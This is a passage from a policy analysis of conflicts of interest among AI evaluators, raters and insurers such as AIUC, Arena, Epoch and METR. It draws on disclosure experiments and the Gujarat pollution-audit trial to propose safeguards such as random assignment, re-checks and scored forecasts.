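The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is testing a voluntary version of this combination. It wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, certifies companies whose agents meet it, and sells insurance against the agents' mistakes. Its customers are businesses that build or use agents, so its work so far concerns ordinary commercial losses more than catastrophes.

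AIUC has also partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Their joint offering combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant checks how a company protects its customers' data. Testers re-examine the agents every quarter. Desai, whose firm does this kind of work, calls the offering a promising step. Quarterly retesting improves on an annual certificate because a company can change the model behind an agent overnight.

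The company under examination pays for the accountant, the certificate and the insurance. AIUC earns nothing directly from the standard, so it presumably has to cover the cost by selling certificates and insurance. If too many customers fail a requirement, AIUC loses sales, and because it also writes the standard, it can rewrite that requirement.

AIUC's best defence is that it pays when an agent it has approved goes wrong. Whether this outweighs the pressure to approve depends on the amounts involved. Suppose a customer would pay a premium of $200,000 a year, and AIUC expects annual claims of $120,000 if the customer's agent is sound and $220,000 if it is badly controlled. From insurance alone, AIUC would lose $20,000 a year by approving the badly controlled agent, so it should refuse. If it also earns $50,000 from the certification, it makes $30,000 by approving the agent and no longer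 has a financial reason to refuse.

The discipline is weaker still if another insurer carries the risk. Many insurance start-ups design and sell policies for a commission while a larger company pays most of the claims. With a 15% commission, the seller in this example would earn $30,000 from the bad agent even without a certification fee, and would lose nothing when the agent failed. The larger insurer would then have the incentive to be careful, and would need to check the certificates itself. Some customers may also want a certificate without insurance, in which case AIUC has only its reputation at stake and the arrangement is hard to distinguish from issuer-pays ratings.

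Because AIUC also insures the agents it certifies, it can approve a doubtful agent and charge the owner more, which an ordinary certifier cannot do. That protects AIUC, but a business choosing between two agents with the same certificate would not learn if one cost twice as much to insure. The premium is a more reliable rating than the certificate, because AIUC loses money if it sets the premium too low. AIUC could publish a premium range with each certificate, along with the share of applicants that fail and the claims from those that pass.

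## Which safeguards work: the cases compared

An insurer such as AIUC can lose money when it misjudges a customer. Few other AI raters face that risk, so the people who rely on them need other protection. The table lists the arrangements that any safeguard has to address and includes credit rating agencies for comparison.

| Case | Who pays | Who chooses the rater | Who sees the result | Other business and stakes |
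|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agencies | Bond issuers | Issuers | Investors, if the issuer publishes the rating | Paid consultations before a rating |
| Arena | Developers and other businesses that buy tests | Nobody for the ranking; developers choose what to test privately | Everyone sees the ranking; only the developer sees its private tests | Investors that also backed OpenAI or Anthropic |
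| Artificial Analysis | Businesses that use AI, and developers | Nobody for the index; clients for private tests | Everyone sees the index; clients see their own tests | Launch support and advice |
| Epoch AI | Mostly one philanthropic funder; OpenAI for FrontierMath | OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath | Everyone sees the scores | Advice to investors; shares in AI and chip companies |
| SemiAnalysis | Funds, chipmakers and cloud companies | Subscribers | Clients see most of it, newsletter readers some | Its founder's shares in start-ups; linked funds |
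| SaferAI and the AI Safety Index | Donors | The raters pick the companies | Everyone | A donor who invested in Anthropic; the index's publisher campaigns for regulation |
| Common Sense Media | Donors, including Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation | It picks the products | Everyone | A joint campaign with OpenAI |
| METR | Donors; developers supply free tokens | Developers decide whether to let it in | Everyone, after any redactions | Staff who may join developers; donors with stakes in Anthropic |
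| Auditors under the White House accord | Developers | Developers | The developer's directors | The accord sets no limits |
| AIUC | The companies it certifies and insures | The same companies | Buyers see the certificate | Insurance; an investor who co-founded Anthropic |

Almost all the AI raters draw on the same small pool of specialists, deal with the same few frontier developers, and need those developers' cooperation even if they refuse payment from them.

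The cases differ most in whether anyone can check the result. Anyone with the right chips can repeat SemiAnalysis's benchmark, and readers can eventually compare its forecasts with what happened. Nobody can redo METR's study of Anthropic without Anthropic's data. The likely direction of bias also varies, since Arena has a reason to please developers and the Future of Life Institute has a reason to rate them harshly. Banning developers' fees would transform Arena but wouldn't affect the institute's AI Safety Index.

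### Disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure is the cheapest and most popular safeguard. It can cover every kind of conflict, including fees, shares and jobs, but it removes none of them and relies on readers to correct for the bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) used jars of coins to test whether people can do that.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, which involved 147 students. Some were estimators, who saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value, earning up to $5 for accuracy. The rest were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

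Advisers in one group earned more when the estimate was accurate, while those in the other two groups earned more when it was too high. In one of those two groups, a note in large type told the estimators about this incentive. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
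| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4. Estimators trusted it less, and the gap between the advice and their own estimates grew by about $2.50, which was not enough. Their average estimate with disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice happened to offset this. Individual estimates were further from the truth than without disclosure. (The increase in error was statistically significant, but the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold.)

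Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a later study that supports the second explanation. Participants judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

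A second experiment, with 261 people, replaced the jars with four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, so advisers had a reputation to protect. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested an average of $236,137 when their conflict of interest was not disclosed and $255,394 when it was. Later experiments by other researchers have given mixed results. Some also found that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but found little harm to the people they advised. At least one found no increase in exaggeration.

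Even a blunt warning may not help readers much. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were told that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low, but this made little difference to how much the suggestion influenced them. Similarly, a reader who learns that a developer paid for a score of 80 may still think of the model as roughly an 80.

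### When disclosure helps

Several researchers have found that disclosing conflicts of interest reduces bias if listeners get feedback, can punish bad advisers, or deal with advisers who have a strong professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to spot. In some, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value and gave advice outside it, which could only be a lie. In one, bad advisers were punished automatically once a listener asked for it.

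Cain was defending his own earlier results, but the objection is a good one for AI. An evaluator who gives a developer the benefit of the doubt on an unclear safeguard is not lying and may believe the verdict. Concern for reputation may not make disclosure work either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment and found that this concern curbed biased advice only when advisers did not disclose their conflict.

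*Nothing to Declare*, which reports three experiments with real money, provides the most useful exception. Disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict, because some of them preferred having nothing to disclose. AI raters can avoid many of their conflicts. For example, an analyst can sell shares in a company before grading it, and an evaluator can postpone talks about a job. A duty to disclose should therefore work best for conflicts involving shares, side services and job talks. It should help least with conflicts over access, because no evaluator can inspect a private model without the developer's permission.

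Disclosure also works better when readers can compare conflicted advice with independent advice. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave conflicted advice less weight if they saw both together, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. Epoch's score of about 10% for o3 gave readers a comparison for OpenAI's 25.2%, but only four months later. Publishing an independent result beside the developer's own would be more useful than disclosing more about funding.

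Disclosure in person carries a further risk. In an experiment by the same researchers, advisers recommended the worse of two prize draws because they gained if the listener chose it. Disclosing this conflict raised the share of listeners who took the bad advice from 52% to 81%. Listeners who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. The effect shrank when they chose in private or had time to think. An official who meets an evaluator in person might feel this social pressure, unlike a stranger reading a system card.

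### The Gujarat trial

The evidence is stronger for changing who hires and pays the rater. Since 1996, plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Until later reforms, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

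Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this type of audit. They randomly put 233 plants into a new system for two years and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
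2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

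Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed that the true figure was 41%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal, and the new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Better incentives rather than better auditors explain the change, because auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one.

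Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, gives this as a 28% cut in emissions. This result is less secure than the one on honesty, because several plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping these reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many stayed above the limit.

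Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. An accurate AI audit would have much less effect if nobody could act on it.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. The changes also depend on one another. If a central pool pays but the plant still picks the auditor, the plant can pick a lenient one. An auditor assigned at random may skip the measurements if the fee is less than the audit costs. With re-checks alone, an auditor still has a reason to be known as lenient, since that wins clients.

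Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus worked. Pollution readings in the auditors' reports rose sharply at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed then could have contributed.

Gujarat's old audit system had several of the rules that people now propose for AI, but false reporting was still widespread. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated.

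3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. It does not list the accuracy bonus among these changes. Software now makes the assignments, so neither officials nor auditors can choose them. J-PAL gives no figures for false reporting since the change, so it is unclear whether the statewide version works as well as the trial.

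### Who would run a common fund for AI?

The fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would copy two of Gujarat's changes by choosing and paying the assessors. They estimate that 0.05% of a leading developer's capital spending would come to between $10 million and $50 million. That is a lot of money for this field. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic took about half a person-year. At $400,000 per person-year, the study would have cost around $210,000 in staff time, and $10 million would pay for 47 such studies. A shortage of qualified people would limit the fund long before it ran out of money.

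Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and supply the first money. An independent non-profit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This breaks the direct link between a developer and its assessor, but the fund itself would depend on developers. If five companies contributed equally and one threatened to leave over a harsh report, the fund would stand to lose a fifth of its income. (The authors had interests of their own. They worked at the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, and SaferAI could apply to the fund for work.)

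Unlike a voluntary fund, a regulator could make contributions compulsory and order developers to grant access. But ministers may want to protect a national champion. The best arrangement is probably for a regulator to collect the money and a separate non-profit to choose the assessors, with no developer voting on appointments. Brundage and colleagues suggest another useful body, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation under standards approved by government. This body could also carry out the re-checks.

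Developers will want to reject some assessors for security reasons, but each refusal they can make without giving a reason restores part of the advantage of choosing their own assessor. Suppose assessors' leniency follows a normal distribution and the developer knows how lenient each one is. If the developer can refuse one assigned assessor without giving a reason, it will do so whenever that assessor is stricter than average. Its final assessor will then be, on average, about 0.4 standard deviations more lenient than one drawn at random. A developer should have to name a specific conflict or security problem, and the fund should decide whether it is serious.

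Random assignment also requires a large pool of qualified assessors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the sample. OpenAI named four embedded assessors, each with a different speciality. An AI fund would usually have to identify teams with the right skills first, exclude people with ties to the developer, and draw lots only if more than one team remained.

Re-checks are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. A second AI evaluator can repeat a capability test if the developer keeps the same version of the model available, but no instrument can measure whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. For that judgment, the fund could have two teams assess the same evidence separately, then publish both conclusions. It should not pay them a bonus for agreeing, because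 the easiest way to agree is to give the answer everyone expects.

### Narrower rules

Outsiders can check a ban on shareholdings more easily than a promise to be fair. If a ban had stopped Dylan Patel from holding a stake in any company that SemiAnalysis graded, nobody would have needed to argue about Fluidstack's Gold rating. Staff with shares they cannot yet sell could assess other companies. A staff ban does not cover donors or investors, whose stakes may be much larger.

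Banning side services has greater drawbacks. By 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing. When American banks had to separate research from investment banking, their analysts' recommendations became less biased but also less informative. A complete ban would remove most of Arena's known income. A cheaper option would be to give the ranking its own staff, whose pay did not depend on sales, and have an outside body approve changes to the rules, but Arena would still depend on developers' fees.

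Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for staff who move in either direction between developers and auditors. To be fair to staff, the evaluator should pay them while they wait. If three people on salaries of $250,000 left for developers each year, six months' pay for each would cost $375,000 in total. METR could afford that, but a small start-up probably couldn't. No waiting period removes the temptation completely, since staff can be lenient in the hope of a future job offer.

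Guaranteed access would protect an evaluator from losing access to the next model after a harsh report, but the guarantee has to be specific to be worth much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. Apollo Research and the British government's evaluator had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

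Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for evaluators, ranging from only sending requests to a model and reading its answers to examining its internal workings and retraining it. They recommend keeping a tested version available after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the work. Greater access takes more of the developer's staff time and increases the risk of leaks, including accidental ones by evaluators who move between rival companies. It also does not stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator.

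A right to publish unfavourable findings prevents a developer from suppressing them. Epoch had this right when it reported that Grok 4 had solved one of 48 problems. The right protects less if the developer can remove the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of METR's November study, or if the people doing the work fear for their careers. Brundage and colleagues recall that the American aviation regulator let Boeing employees certify parts on its behalf. In internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

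Publishing every test that a developer commissions would end rating shopping. If a developer commissioned three ratings, readers would see all three instead of only the best, and could take the average. Selection would not inflate that average, and the average's typical error is about 0.58 times that of a single rater. Leading medical journals moved in this direction in 2005, when they began to refuse clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. For AI, the rule should bind the rater as well as the developer, so that the developer cannot withhold a bad result. Developers could still test in-house as often as they liked.

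### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts are easier to check than safety ratings, as long as each one states a probability, a date and a way to decide what happened. The claim that AI agents will soon transform logistics is too vague to score, but anyone could score a forecast that gives a 70% chance that a named company will ship a million of its new chips by 30 June 2027.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

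B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Consider two analysts who answer the same four hypothetical questions:

| Event by the end of 2027 | Outcome | Cautious analyst | Squared error | Bold analyst | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new chip ships | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
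| A data centre opens | No | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| A developer releases a model | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| An export rule takes effect | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.145** | | **0.228** |

Both analysts were on the right side of 50% three times out of four, so they tie on a simple count. The cautious analyst has the better Brier score because the bold one was so confident and wrong about the data centre.

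The score also rewards honesty. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Somebody who believes the probability is 60% but says 80% to sound more striking adds 0.04 to their expected score, a direct penalty for the exaggeration that subscriptions tend to encourage. But scores also vary by chance, so it would take about 92 independent questions of this kind before the expected difference was large enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

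Scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions. An analyst who gives a 98% chance to near-certainties will score very well without knowing anything useful. The record also has to include every forecast, which subscription services could arrange by releasing their reports after a year. Even then, scoring does not stop forecasters from trading, and someone who can profit by moving a share price may accept a worse score.

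When an event is rare, a forecaster who underestimates the risk can score better for decades than one who gets it right. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. One forecaster correctly says 1%, and another says 0.1%. The second scores better in every year without a disaster. There is an 82% chance that no disaster happens in 20 years, in which case the second forecaster will have the better score over the whole period.

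Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 until 2040, but forecasters can break a long prediction into dated steps, such as how much computing power developers will use next year or how well models will do on a particular test. A good record on these steps is encouraging, but that skill may not carry over to predicting what a much more capable AI would do.

### A minimum for each product

Every rater should publish the share of its income that comes from each large payer, and any stake that its owners, staff or main donors hold in the companies it judges. Beyond that, each product needs different protection:

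| Product | Minimum safeguards | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rankings | Limit private variants and publish all their scores after launch; retest the version that customers get | Less income from private tests; developers reveal their failures |
| Safety scorecards | Publish individual grades without names; have outsiders re-score a sample; leave out questions about the rater's own campaigns | Some experts' time; visible disagreement on the panel |
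| Audits and evaluations | Let somebody other than the developer choose and pay; re-check a sample; guarantee access and the right to publish; bar job talks during the work | Scarce staff, delays and a greater risk of leaks |
| Forecasts | Give dated probabilities; release every forecast after a delay; disclose investments and restrict trading around publication | Less exclusive research for subscribers; a public record of mistakes |

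The safeguards for scorecards are the least burdensome. SaferAI graded 12 safety frameworks, so a one-quarter sample would contain three. If two outsiders each spent two days on each framework in the sample, they would need 12 working days in total. For forecasters, the main burden would be embarrassment.

Rankings are more expensive to reform. If Arena charges in proportion to the number of variants tested, a limit of three would cut its income from a developer that now tests 27 by almost 90%. Arena could charge more for each test, or get more of its income from businesses that use AI.

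Audits have the least protection against conflicts of interest, although they need the most. A compulsory fund would require a law, but developers could give up the choice of auditor without one. The six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to hire their auditors. They could ask an outside body to pick from a list of qualified firms, and would lose little except control over the choice.
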